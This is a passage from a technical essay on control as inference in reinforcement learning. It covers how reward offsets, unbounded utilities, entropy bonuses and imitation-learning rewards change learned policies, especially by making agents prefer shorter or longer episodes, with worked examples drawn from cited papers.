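The first term is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which an outcome exceeds the prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this term. Computing the second term requires C.

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, use the maximum reward as the constant for a single step but note that the maximum of the value function is generally unknown. If the largest reward is r_max, then r_max/(1 − γ) is always high enough, but it may be far too high. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 only once and otherwise gets nothing. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100, although no return exceeds 1. At a temperature of one, every state's probability of "optimal" is then at most e^−99, so the logarithm in the update is practically zero and the method becomes ordinary temporal-difference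 learning.

Kobayashi avoids the constant in two ways. Letting the temperature approach zero removes the second term and recovers the ordinary update. The alternative is to swap the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which leads to an update proportional to

τ(exp((Q − V)/τ) − 1)

To reach this formula, Kobayashi multiplies out a leftover factor that contains C, and acknowledges that this biases the gradient without changing its direction. The resulting rule is optimistic. At a temperature of one, an outcome that beats the prediction by 1 pushes V up by 1.72 units, while one that falls short by 1 pushes it down by only 0.63. Learning settles where V = τ log E[exp(Q/τ)], and an average of exponentials also makes exact conditioning risk-seeking. *DROP* (2024) builds on this rule and likewise leaves the maximum return implicit. The optimistic rule removes the unknown constant,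 but it differs from the learning rule that the first divergence gave.

Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, keep the second term and study its effect. At high temperatures the update is roughly proportional to log((C − V)/(C − Q)), so it depends on how close the agent's values are to the ceiling C. If V is 9 and Q is 9.5, the logarithm is 0.69 with a ceiling of 10 and 0.05 with a ceiling of 20. If the agent revises its estimate of the ceiling from 10 to 20 during training, the same experience has less than a tenth of its former effect.

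Takahashi and colleagues reject estimating the maximum value. The estimate has to rise whenever the agent meets a higher value, to keep the "probability" from exceeding one, and they expect frequent changes to make learning unstable. They also expect the estimate to be too low, because an agent that is still learning has usually not found the best outcomes.

A moving estimate can cause errors even in a method that conditions only on "optimal", if the method stores old likelihoods. Suppose the highest reward so far is 5, so a step with that reward gets a likelihood of 1. If a later step gets a reward of 8, that becomes the new maximum, and the step also gets a likelihood of 1. The two stored likelihoods are equal, but the second should be e³, or about 20, times the first. Storing the rewards and recomputing the likelihoods avoids the error.

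Takahashi and colleagues split the reward into a positive part and a negative part, learn separate values and policies for each, and mix the two policies. The negative part has a known maximum of zero, but the positive part has a known minimum of zero, so for the positive part they reverse the definition and make exp(−V/τ) the probability of "not optimal". In trials with a real robot hand turning a valve, policies trained this way succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts, against 35 of 50 for conventional training. This shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of an advantage because only five policies were trained with each method.

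The split is a drawback for anyone who cares about invariance, because it makes learning depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward turns a punishment of −0.5 into a reward of 0.5, which the agent then learns about under a different rule. The same shift would not change the optimal policy of an ordinary maximizer in a discounted problem that never ends.

### When the weights have no finite sum

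The second condition, a finite partition function, always holds in a task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. It can fail when the length is open. Take a discounted problem in which every step has reward r and is followed, with probability 1 − γ, by a move to the absorbing state. Under exact conditioning, the backward message β is the expected weight of everything from the present step onwards. The present step contributes exp(r). After that the process either stops, and all later factors are one, or continues and faces the same situation again:

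β = exp(r)(1 − γ + γβ)

β = exp(r)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ exp(r))

The message is finite only if γ exp(r) is below one, which means r must be below −log γ, or about 0.01005 for γ = 0.99. Each additional step multiplies the probability of surviving that long by 0.99 and the weight by exp(r), so their product grows when r is above the limit.

| Reward per step | Backward message, γ = 0.99 | Value under fixed-dynamics inference |
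|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 | −100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.010 | 201 | 1.0 |
| 0.011 | Infinite | 1.1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 100 |

Above the limit, the closed formula still returns a number. For r = 0.011 it gives −10.6, although every term in the underlying sum is positive. A program that solves the equation directly can therefore produce a negative weight without any error message. If the program adds up the terms instead, the total grows without bound.

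With a temperature of α, the limit on the reward per step becomes −α log γ, so when γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step needs a temperature above 99.5. The scale of the reward therefore determines whether a posterior exists. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward always solves the problem, because rewards of zero or less keep the message at or below one.

The sum can converge even when some rewards are positive. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and −2, each pair of steps multiplies the weight by e^−1, so the sum converges. With finitely many states, the general test uses a matrix whose entry for each pair of states is exp(r) times the discounted transition probability, averaged over the action prior. The messages are finite for every state exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one. Rawlik and colleagues instead apply the discount to the rewards, which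 removes this restriction because no trajectory's weight can then exceed exp(r_max/(1 − γ)).

In undiscounted tasks with loops, even negative rewards can be too high. Imagine a junction with three actions. Two lead back to the junction with reward r, and the third ends the episode with reward 0. There are 2ⁿ paths that loop n times before ending, each with weight exp(nr), and their sum is

1 + 2 exp(r) + 4 exp(2r) + … = 1/(1 − 2 exp(r))

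The sum over paths is finite only if r is below −log 2 (about −0.69). At r = −0.5 it diverges, because the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink. An ordinary maximizer can still solve the task by ending the episode at once. Fixed-dynamics inference doesn't help, because nothing in this task is random, so both methods use the same sum.

The cause is the missing action prior. The sum gives each action a weight of one, as in Levine's softened maximum, instead of its prior probability of one third. Restoring the prior gives (1/3)/(1 − (2/3) exp(r)), which is finite for every r below log 1.5, or about 0.41. At this junction, the choice between summing and averaging over actions can therefore determine whether there is a policy to compute. The nonpositivity requirement is useful as a guarantee that the total weight cannot exceed one, provided the prior is a proper distribution,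 because it keeps every likelihood at or below one.

With discounting, fixed-dynamics inference gives finite values for any bounded reward and finite number of actions. The last column of the table shows the value when there is only one action and therefore no entropy bonus, which is r/(1 − γ). Rawat explains the general result by noting that the update is a contraction. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one update, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. Ordinary reward maximization has the same guarantee and rate of convergence. Positive rewards also cause no problem when the number of steps is fixed. The control-as-inference agent in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* plans with rewards between 0 and 1 in such a setting.

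### Utilities with no ceiling

So far we have assumed that the reward has a maximum, even if nobody knows its value. Daniel Kokotajlo questioned that assumption in a comment on johnswentworth's post about utility and description length. In the post's code, better states have shorter descriptions. No description can be shorter than zero bits, so the code implies a limit on how good a state can be. But someone who values pleasure minus pain, or the number of paperclips, may not accept such a limit.

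In the post's formula, if each paperclip adds 1 to utility and α = 1, each one must shorten the description by 1.44 bits. A description that starts at 100 bits therefore has room for 69 paperclips. Another commenter, Sonata Green, reached a similar conclusion for codes with whole-number lengths, where a description of length E leaves room for at most E successive improvements.

Rohin Shah replied that a higher possible utility requires a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before it is optimized. Describing the unoptimized state might take 100 bits for a world with room for only 10 paperclips, and 10^101 bits for a world with room for 10^100. The perfectly optimized state could take a single bit in either world, so optimization can reduce the description length by more in the bigger one.

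johnswentworth, who reported having spent about a day on the same problem, gave a construction that makes this precise. Consider a world that can hold fewer than n paperclips, with utility equal to their number, and then let n grow. The description length of a state with X paperclips is log Z − αX, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. With α = 1 and n = 10, a state with no paperclips takes 13.6 bits and one with nine takes 0.7. With n = 100, the same two states take 143.5 and 130.5 bits. Both lengths tend to infinity, but the difference between them remains 13 bits. The best state in each world takes 0.7 bits, much as in Shah's picture. johnswentworth therefore proposes dropping log Z and measuring every description relative to it. What remains is an improper distribution, a set of weights whose sum is infinite. Bayesian statisticians use such distributions as priors.

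This answers Kokotajlo's objection, but only for comparisons. Relative lengths have no lower bound, and differences between them still match differences in utility, so an agent that minimizes expected relative length ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer does if the expectations are finite. But the code no longer exists in the limit, because every state would need an infinitely long description. Leon Lang, reviewing the post, therefore listed a finite world among its assumptions and noted that the post does not state it.

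The replies help less when an agent must sample from the distribution. johnswentworth's simplest example is a utility of 1 for every whole number of paperclips. This utility is bounded, and subtracting its maximum makes it zero everywhere, yet the sum of the exponentials is still infinite. An expected-utility maximizer can pick any number, but an agent that samples in proportion to exp(utility) would need a uniform distribution over all whole numbers, which doesn't exist. Statisticians can tolerate an improper prior because the data usually turn it into a proper posterior. Here, only an action prior that falls off quickly enough could make the distribution proper.

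Unbounded utilities also cause trouble for expected-utility theory. A lottery that gives a utility of 2ⁿ with probability 2^−n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, has infinite expected utility. Exact conditioning at a temperature of one fails even when utility grows more slowly. If the lottery gives a utility of n instead of 2ⁿ, its expected utility is 2, so an ordinary maximizer and fixed-dynamics inference can both evaluate it, but exact conditioning can't because the average of exp(n) is infinite.

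Rewards with no lower bound cause much less trouble. As johnswentworth notes, the exponential turns very negative utilities into probabilities close to zero, so terrible outcomes add almost nothing to the sum. A reward of minus infinity rules a step out, and exact conditioning fails only if every possible trajectory contains such a step. Under fixed-dynamics inference, an action whose expected return is minus infinity gets probability zero, and an ordinary maximizer avoids it too, as long as some alternative has a finite value.

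If there are infinitely many outcomes and no prior to weight them, utility must be unbounded below, because the sum of the exponentials can converge only if its terms shrink to zero. Utility must also fall fast enough for the sum to converge. For example, if the utility of X paperclips is −log(X + 1), the sum is infinite at a scale of α = 1 and about 1.64 at α = 2, so doubling the scale turns an improper distribution into a proper one.

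## Setting the offset when episodes can end

Levine writes that subtracting the maximum reward at every step, which is an offset, gives an "exactly equivalent" reward, and Rawat makes a similar claim about the optimal policy. Both claims are correct when every episode has the same number of steps, the case Levine's derivation covers. They can fail when the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts, as in a maze with an exit or a job search that ends when the worker accepts an offer.

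### How an offset favors short or long trajectories

Take a trajectory of L steps and add a constant c to each reward. At a temperature of one, its likelihood becomes

exp((r₁ + c) + … + (r_L + c)) = exp(return) × exp(cL)

The prior probability of the trajectory does not depend on the reward, so the posterior changes only through the new factor:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × exp(cL)

Adding an offset c to the reward at every step multiplies the weight of an L-step trajectory by exp(cL). If all trajectories have the same length, normalization removes this factor. The probability that every step is optimal changes, but the policy doesn't depend on it. If lengths differ, the offset multiplies the odds of an L₁-step trajectory against an L₂-step one by exp(c(L₁ − L₂)), so a negative offset favors short trajectories and a positive one favors long ones. With a temperature of α, c becomes c/α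 in these factors.

Small offsets add up over long episodes. Subtracting 0.1 per step multiplies a trajectory's odds relative to a shorter one by about 0.90 if it has one extra step, and by about 0.000045 if it has 100 extra steps. An offset also has more effect when the posterior is divided between short and long trajectories, because the average length changes with the offset c at a rate equal to the variance of the length. This variance is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on trajectories of one length.

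When chance also affects episode length, the offset's effect depends on the inference method. Under fixed-dynamics inference, the offset adds c times the expected number of steps to the objective, so it favors policies with longer episodes on average if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative. Under exact conditioning, the offset also changes the agent's beliefs about the chance events that end an episode, so it can matter even when no action affects the length.

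### A choice between two routes

An agent chooses once between two routes with equal prior probability. The short route ends the episode after one step with a reward of 0. The long route takes five steps, with a reward of 1 at each. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the temperature is 1. The returns are 0 and 5, so the posterior probability of the long route is e⁵/(1 + e⁵), or 0.993.

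Now suppose the largest reward in the task is 2 and neither route reaches it. To keep every likelihood at or below one, the analyst subtracts 2 from every reward. The short route then has a return of −2 and the long route a return of −5, so the probability of the long route falls to 0.047. The same procedure would give the long route a probability of 0.731 if the largest reward were 1 and 0.0009 if it were 3, so the agent's choice between the routes depends on a reward that it cannot reach by either one.

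The subtraction replaces each reward with its shortfall from the best possible step. The short route has one step with a shortfall of 2, and the long route has five steps with a shortfall of 1 each, so the short route has the smaller total shortfall even though it earns nothing.

Subtracting d from every reward gives returns of −d for the short route and 5 − 5d for the long one, so the log-odds of the long route are 5 − 4d. The routes are equally likely at d = 1.25, which is the long route's extra original return divided by its extra steps. Any two routes of different lengths are equally likely when d equals this ratio. If the longer route has the higher original return, subtracting more than this ratio makes the shorter route more likely.

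The problem is most obvious in tasks with the same reward at every step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that the goal is then to last as long as possible if the reward is positive, and to finish as soon as possible if it is negative. In Cart Pole, a standard test problem, the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Subtracting the maximum reward of 1 makes every reward zero, so all policies have the same return. Subtracting more than 1 makes it best to drop the pole at once.

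In Mountain Car, another standard problem, the reward is -1 for each step until an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill. These rewards are already negative and need no shift. Subtracting their maximum, -1, would raise every reward to 0 and remove the incentive to reach the top.

### Shifting the absorbing state too

The short route gained because the analyst shifted only the rewards for steps before the end of the episode and left the absorbing state that follows at zero. In the original task, zero was lower than the 1 per step on the long route. After the shift, it is the highest possible reward, with a likelihood of one, and an agent that ends the episode early receives it at every remaining step.

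The remedy is to shift the absorbing state's reward as well. With a horizon of five steps, the short route consists of one real step and four absorbing steps. If each of these five steps has a reward of −2, the short route's return is −10. The long route's return is still −5, so the difference is 5, as it was originally.

| Treatment | Return of short route | Return of long route | Probability of long route |
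|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Subtract 2 from real steps only | −2 | −5 | 0.047 |
| Also add four absorbing steps at 0 to the short route | −2 | −5 | 0.047 |
| Also add four absorbing steps at −2 to the short route | −10 | −5 | 0.993 |
| Add four absorbing steps at −2 to both routes | −10 | −13 | 0.047 |

Padding works only if it brings all trajectories to the same total length. Adding the same number of steps to both routes, as in the last row, leaves the difference in length unchanged. A longer common horizon also works. With ten steps, the returns are −20 and −15, and the long route again has a probability of 0.993.

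A program can add the offsets for all the extra steps at once when the episode ends, instead of simulating those steps. With a horizon of T and an offset of c, a trajectory that ends after L steps receives an additional c(T − L). For the short route this is −2 × 4, or −8. To plan correctly, the agent must know how many steps have passed, because this amount depends on when the episode ends.

The control-as-inference agent in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* uses an offset safely. It plans over a fixed number of steps, and its model includes an artificial "pseudo-state". The offset applies to this state as well as the real ones, so all values at a given step fall by the same amount.

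Padding is harder in an undiscounted task with no limit on its length, because the shifted rewards in the absorbing state would sum to minus infinity. The analyst must then impose a horizon or a discount. Alternatively, the analyst can leave the reward unshifted and treat exp(r) as a weight, provided that the weights have a finite sum. In the two-route example, this keeps the original probability of 0.993.

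### What ordinary maximization shares

An ordinary maximizer also compares −d with 5 − 5d, so it switches routes at the same point.

| Subtracted from each real step | Ordinary maximizer's choice | Probability of long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long | 0.993 |
| 1 | Long | 0.731 |
| 1.25 | Either | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | Short | 0.269 |
| 2 | Short | 0.047 |

Rawat's claim is about the optimal policy, so we can test it with an ordinary maximizer. Suppose a worker receives an offer worth 10 or 20 each month, with equal probability. Rejecting an offer gives a reward of 0, while accepting one gives its full value and ends the search. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, waiting for an offer of 20 is worth about 16.4, so the worker should reject an offer of 10. If the analyst subtracts the maximum of 20 from every reward, accepting 10 gives −10, while rejecting it gives −20 now and at most 0 later,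 so the optimal policy becomes accepting the first offer.

The same mistake appears in work that doesn't use optimality variables. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a lemma that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its proof adds a constant to every Q-value and shows that the Q-values still satisfy the recursion for optimal values. For a reward offset of c, that constant has to be c/(1 − γ). This works only if every state has a successor, because the value of a terminal state stays at zero. The lemma is therefore correct for discounted tasks that never end, but its statement omits that condition. Müller and Kudenko find the same omission in earlier work by Sun and colleagues on constant reward shifts.

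Differences in length also cause trouble when the reward is unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies a common method that infers rewards from people's choices between pairs of short trajectories. The paper proves that if trajectories of different lengths are possible from the same state, the method may learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies, even with unlimited data.

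Offsets are dangerous even without the likelihood reading, but that reading forces the analyst to use one whenever the maximum reward is positive. Because exp(r) has to be a probability, the rewards must be shifted down, which favors shorter episodes. An ordinary maximizer can work with rewards of any size, so a shift is optional and can go in either direction.

Under the likelihood reading, the agent also responds gradually to the offset, whereas the maximizer switches routes suddenly. Subtracting 1 doesn't change the maximizer's route, but the agent that samples from the posterior goes from taking the short route 0.7 per cent of the time to 27 per cent. By the stricter standard that every action must keep its exact probability, any nonzero offset is harmful here. Lowering the temperature makes the response more abrupt, but the two routes are still equally likely at the same offset. At a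 temperature of 0.1, the long route has a probability of 0.88 when d is 1.2 and 0.12 when d is 1.3.

### An offset as potential shaping

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, explains both why an offset is harmless in a discounted task that never ends and why termination changes that. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies for every choice of Φ. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, to additions that did not have this form. They also proved that any other change, apart from positive scaling, can lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

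If Φ has the same value in every state, shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ to each reward. An offset of c is therefore potential shaping with

Φ = c/(γ − 1)

With γ = 0.9 and c = −2, this gives Φ = 20. In a task that never ends, the offset lowers every return by the same amount, 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so it doesn't change the agent's choices.

In a task that ends, Φ has to be zero at termination. Otherwise, the return after n steps contains an uncancelled term, γⁿΦ(last state). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the reason shaping can change the optimal policy in finite episodes.

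The leftover from an offset depends on the length of the episode. With γ = 0.9, the original discounted return is 0 for the short route and 4.10 for the long route. The leftover is 0.9 × 20, or 18, for the short route and 0.9⁵ × 20, or 11.81, for the long route. The short route's leftover is larger by 6.19, which outweighs the long route's original advantage of 4.10, so the probability of the long route falls from 0.984 to 0.110.

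Setting Φ to zero at termination makes the last shaping reward −20 instead of −2. The extra −18 equals the discounted value, at the last step, of receiving −2 at every later step. An absorbing state with its reward shifted by −2 would contribute the same amount, so setting Φ to zero is equivalent to padding the episode with that state. This correction restores the probability of 0.984.

With no discounting, a constant Φ adds nothing to the reward, because γ − 1 is zero. An offset can still be potential shaping if Φ is allowed to depend on time. With a horizon of T, the potential after t steps is

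Φ_t = −c(T − t)

This potential adds c to the reward at every step and reaches zero at the horizon. In the undiscounted two-route example, where c is −2 and T is 5, the potential is 10 at the start and 8 after one step. The short route ends there, and the −8 added at the end of the episode cancels the remaining 8.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. The standard way to guarantee this is to set the potential to zero at termination. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Grześ did this by adjusting the potential at the end of each episode. The adjustment still works when the episode can end at different times or in different states.

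Müller and Kudenko also apply the rule to episodes cut off by a time limit. A limit of 200 steps makes an offset safe only if every episode lasts all 200. If the agent can reach a goal or fail earlier, episode lengths still differ.

But the correction can make learning harder. With γ = 0.99 and an offset of −2, the reward changes by −200 on the last step and by −2 on every other step. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards at termination can distort exploration. The agent may avoid every terminal state, including the goal, if these rewards are negative, or focus on ending the episode wherever it can if they are positive.

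Some researchers give up the guarantee to make exploration easier. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* considers tasks that give reward only at a goal. Until the agent finds the goal, shaping that cancels over each episode gives every episode the same return, however close the agent came. The method therefore lets the shaping affect returns during exploration, but its full procedure still converges to an optimal policy for the original task.

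### Changes that preserve the maximum-entropy policy

Potential shaping also meets the stricter standard. Under fixed-dynamics inference, suppose that shaping lowers the value of each state, V(s), by Φ(s). For an action that leads to state s′, the new Q-value averages

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

Each action's Q-value in state s thus falls by Φ(s), and V(s) falls by the same amount, as assumed. The policy depends only on Q − V, so every action keeps its probability. Skalse and colleagues complete the proof by noting that the recursion has only one solution.

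Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, given fixed transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. Redistribution keeps each action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action wins or loses with equal probability, a reward of 4 for winning and 0 for losing can become 2 for either.

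This theorem yields a test for an offset that leaves the absorbing state at zero. For the offset to be harmless, some Φ must produce an average shaping reward of c for every action before the end, and zero afterwards. In the absorbing state, (γ − 1)Φ must be zero, so Φ is zero there. In every other state, each action must satisfy

Φ(s) = −c + γE[Φ(next state)]

Writing Φ(s) as −cN(s) turns this into

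N(s) = 1 + γE[N(next state)]

N(s) is the expected number of remaining steps, with later steps discounted. The offset therefore preserves the maximum-entropy policy if and only if, in every state, this number doesn't depend on what the agent does. The two routes don't meet this condition, because the discounted number of steps is 1 for the short route and 4.10 for the long one. A task meets it if episodes end only through a random stop that is equally likely after every action. Levine's construction for discounting ends episodes this way, so an offset there doesn't change the policy that fixed-dynamics inference gives, even if the absorbing state keeps its reward of zero.

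Optimal policies tolerate a much larger set of changes. Skalse and Abate describe this set by letting the designer choose any function ψ of the state as the new optimal value. The new rewards must then satisfy

E[new reward + γψ(next state)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The other actions can fall short by any amount. In the discounted two-route example, this allows any subtraction smaller than 1.32, where the routes tie. But subtracting 1 already lowers the long route's probability from 0.984 to 0.731.

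An intermediate standard requires that all policies, including suboptimal ones, keep the same ranking by expected return. Skalse and Abate prove that the reward changes that meet this standard are potential shaping, redistribution, positive scaling and combinations of these. The table applies the three standards to discounted tasks.

| Change to the reward | Same optimal actions | Same ranking of policies | Same maximum-entropy policy |
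|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping with Φ zero at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribution over next states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offset that includes the absorbing state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Offset on real steps only, when actions affect the expected discounted length | Depends on size and sign | Generally no | No |
| Lower reward for a suboptimal action | Yes | Generally no | No |

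An offset applied only to real steps occasionally preserves the ranking of policies. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, subtracting another 1 doubles every reward. Doubling is a positive scaling, so the ranking stays the same, but the maximum-entropy policy becomes less random.

Skalse and Abate also show that the stricter invariance can arise without inference about optimality. They consider an agent that computes ordinary optimal Q-values and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). Exactly the same reward changes leave this agent's policy and the maximum-entropy policy unchanged. Both policies depend on the differences between action values.

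## Offsets added by entropy bonuses and learned rewards

An agent's reward can contain an offset that nobody chose. Maximum-entropy algorithms add a bonus for randomness at every step until the episode ends, and the average bonus acts as an offset. In imitation learning, the formula that converts a classifier's output into reward determines whether a typical step's reward is positive or negative. In both cases, the agent may lengthen or shorten its episodes for reasons unrelated to the task.

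### The constant inside an entropy bonus

In a state with A actions, the entropy of a policy is

H(π) = log A − KL(π ‖ uniform)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are four actions, and the policy takes one of them with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its entropy is 0.94, which is log 4 (1.39) minus a divergence of 0.45. At a temperature of 0.2, an entropy bonus adds 0.19 to the step, while a penalty for diverging from the uniform distribution subtracts 0.09. The gap of 0.28 is the temperature times log A, and it is the same for every policy. An entropy bonus is therefore a divergence penalty plus an offset of α log A.

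The two-route choice shows how that offset favors longer episodes. With 2 subtracted from every reward, the short route has a return of −2 and the long route −5, so the long route has a probability of 0.047. If the agent can press either of two identical buttons at each of the last four steps of the long route, there are 16 long trajectories instead of one. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of one, all 16 count in full and the probability of the long route rises to 0.44, while with a divergence penalty each gets a sixteenth of the weight and the probability stays at 0.047. An agent that only maximizes expected return takes the short route with or without the buttons.

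If the number of actions varies between states, so does the offset. The maximum entropy bonus is 2.08α in a state with eight actions and 0.69α in a state with two, so the agent favors states with more actions even in a task that never ends.

With continuous actions, the constant is the logarithm of the size of the action range, which depends on the units. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1 has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If the same action runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61, and the bonus becomes a penalty that favors short episodes. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives the example of changing a robot's acceleration units from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared, and argues that the optimal policy should stay the same. This conversion multiplies the numbers by about 11,811 and raises the entropy by 9.4 per action dimension.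 At a temperature of 0.2, that adds 1.9 per dimension to the reward at every step. With the usual entropy, this gain is the same in all states, but in a task that can end it may outweigh the task's own rewards. The paper adjusts the temperature to keep the regularizer's range under control. That evens out the bonus between states with different action spaces, but a bonus that stops when the episode ends still affects how long an episode the agent prefers.

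### A chain that the agent does not finish

Soft actor-critic, a popular maximum-entropy algorithm from 2018, uses entropy in two places. Its actor, the network that chooses actions, is trained to be random in the current state. Its critic, the network that estimates Q-values, also counts the entropy of later states, because it learns to match

r + γE[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

When the episode ends, the critic's target is only r. The entropy in the critic's target, not the entropy in the actor's update, therefore affects the value of a longer episode.

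Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, called this effect reward inflation and showed it on a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and receives −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes with a reward of 0. An action is a number from −1 to 1. Actions below 0.8 move the agent left, and the rest move it right. A uniformly random policy therefore moves right only 10 per cent of the time and needs about 9,200 steps on average to finish. But its entropy is log 2, so at a temperature of 0.2 the entropy bonus adds about 0.14 per step, raising the reward for each step from −0.05 to about 0.09.

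With Yu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth about 9. Walking straight to the end is worth about −1.5, because the agent must confine its actions to the top tenth of the range, which makes the entropy negative. A divergence penalty would remove the constant log 2 and reverse this comparison, making wandering worth −5 and the direct walk about −2.

Yu and colleagues trained each version of the algorithm with nine random seeds and a limit of 50 steps per episode. At a fixed temperature of 0.2, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress. With automatic temperature tuning, it eventually succeeded every time but needed more experience. Its value estimates also rose far above the true returns before falling.

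The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. After two million steps of training, the robot was doing the splits. It stayed upright and went nowhere, so its episodes ran up to the 1,600-step time limit. This behavior began after about one million training steps, while the entropy bonus was still positive. The bonus had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot took much longer to stop. An offset can therefore affect the outcome even if it disappears during training.

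Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. SACZero subtracts a moving average from the entropy bonus so the bonus averages zero. SACLite removes entropy from the critic but keeps it in the actor. Both solved the chain and improved on the original algorithm on the ordinary walking task. SACLite beat SACZero on a harder walking course with pits and stairs.

Their wider experiments suggest that the offset is only part of the problem. In versions of the chain that never end, all three algorithms did equally well, as the theory predicts. But in two robot-arm tasks that also never end, the original algorithm did much worse than SACLite. One possible explanation from Yu and colleagues is that the average bonus keeps changing during training, so the values the critic has to learn keep changing too. Another is that the bonus differs between states and so draws the agent away from the task, which would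 explain why SACZero sometimes lagged behind SACLite. On four standard locomotion tasks, the three algorithms had very similar learning curves. In three of those tasks, an episode ends early when the robot gets into an unhealthy position, so a bonus for lasting longer may have encouraged behavior that also helped with the task.

SACLite also has a theoretical drawback. Its agent ignores the randomness of its later choices when it values an action, so its policy is no longer the posterior that fixed-dynamics inference gives. Keeping the divergence from an explicit action prior in the critic instead preserves that posterior.

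### What later algorithms do with the bonus

Practice is still divided. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, presents the original critic target, which includes entropy in the value of later states and a flag for termination. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses this critic target to train an underwater robot that follows pipelines. Its target entropy is −1.8, and the temperature cannot fall below 0.018. A policy at the target entropy therefore loses at least 0.032 per step, which gives it a small but permanent incentive to finish the route.

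*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies how entropy regularization affects safety, a setting where the offset helps the designer. An agent whose episode ends in failure can't collect any more entropy bonuses, which adds to the penalty for failing. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.2, losing log 2 of entropy at every future step reduces the discounted return by 13.9. But raising the temperature to make the policy more random also increases this penalty.

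*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) measures the effect by training two critics, one that includes entropy from later steps and one that leaves it out. The actor still follows the first. The difference between the critics' estimates shows how much of an action's value comes from entropy rather than reward.

In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose the zero point of the entropy bonus. Their policy adds Gaussian noise to each action, and the bonus is the temperature times the average, over action dimensions, of the log of the noise level minus a target. A policy with exactly the target noise gets no bonus, however many joints the robot has. They still found that using entropy only in the actor generally worked well and was easier to tune. They also recommend using the same noise level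 in every state. An entropy bonus in the critic would then be a constant offset within each episode, so it could affect the policy only through the episode's length.

These methods differ mainly in which policy they treat as neutral.

| Term in the critic | Policy with a value of zero | Effect on episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, discrete actions | Deterministic | Favors longer episodes |
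| Minus the divergence from uniform | Uniform | Favors shorter episodes |
| Entropy minus its moving average | As random as the recent average | Small on average |
| Entropy minus a target | As random as the target | Longer above the target, shorter below it |
| No entropy | Every policy | None |

### Rewards that are log-probabilities

Adversarial imitation learning replaces the reward function with demonstrations by an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates D(s, a), the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's, and the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behavior.

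One common reward is log D, which is literally a log-likelihood, with "came from the expert" in place of "optimal". It can never exceed zero, so there is no need to subtract a maximum. But every step lowers the total reward, so the agent benefits from ending the episode. Another common choice is −log(1 − D), which can never be negative, so the agent benefits from continuing. Adding the two gives a reward that can have either sign.

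*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists these three formulas and a fourth, −ℓ exp(ℓ), where ℓ = log D − log(1 − D). For an ideal discriminator, ℓ is the log of how often the expert visits a state and action divided by how often the agent does. Each formula comes from a different measure of the distance between the expert's behavior and the agent's.

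| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 |

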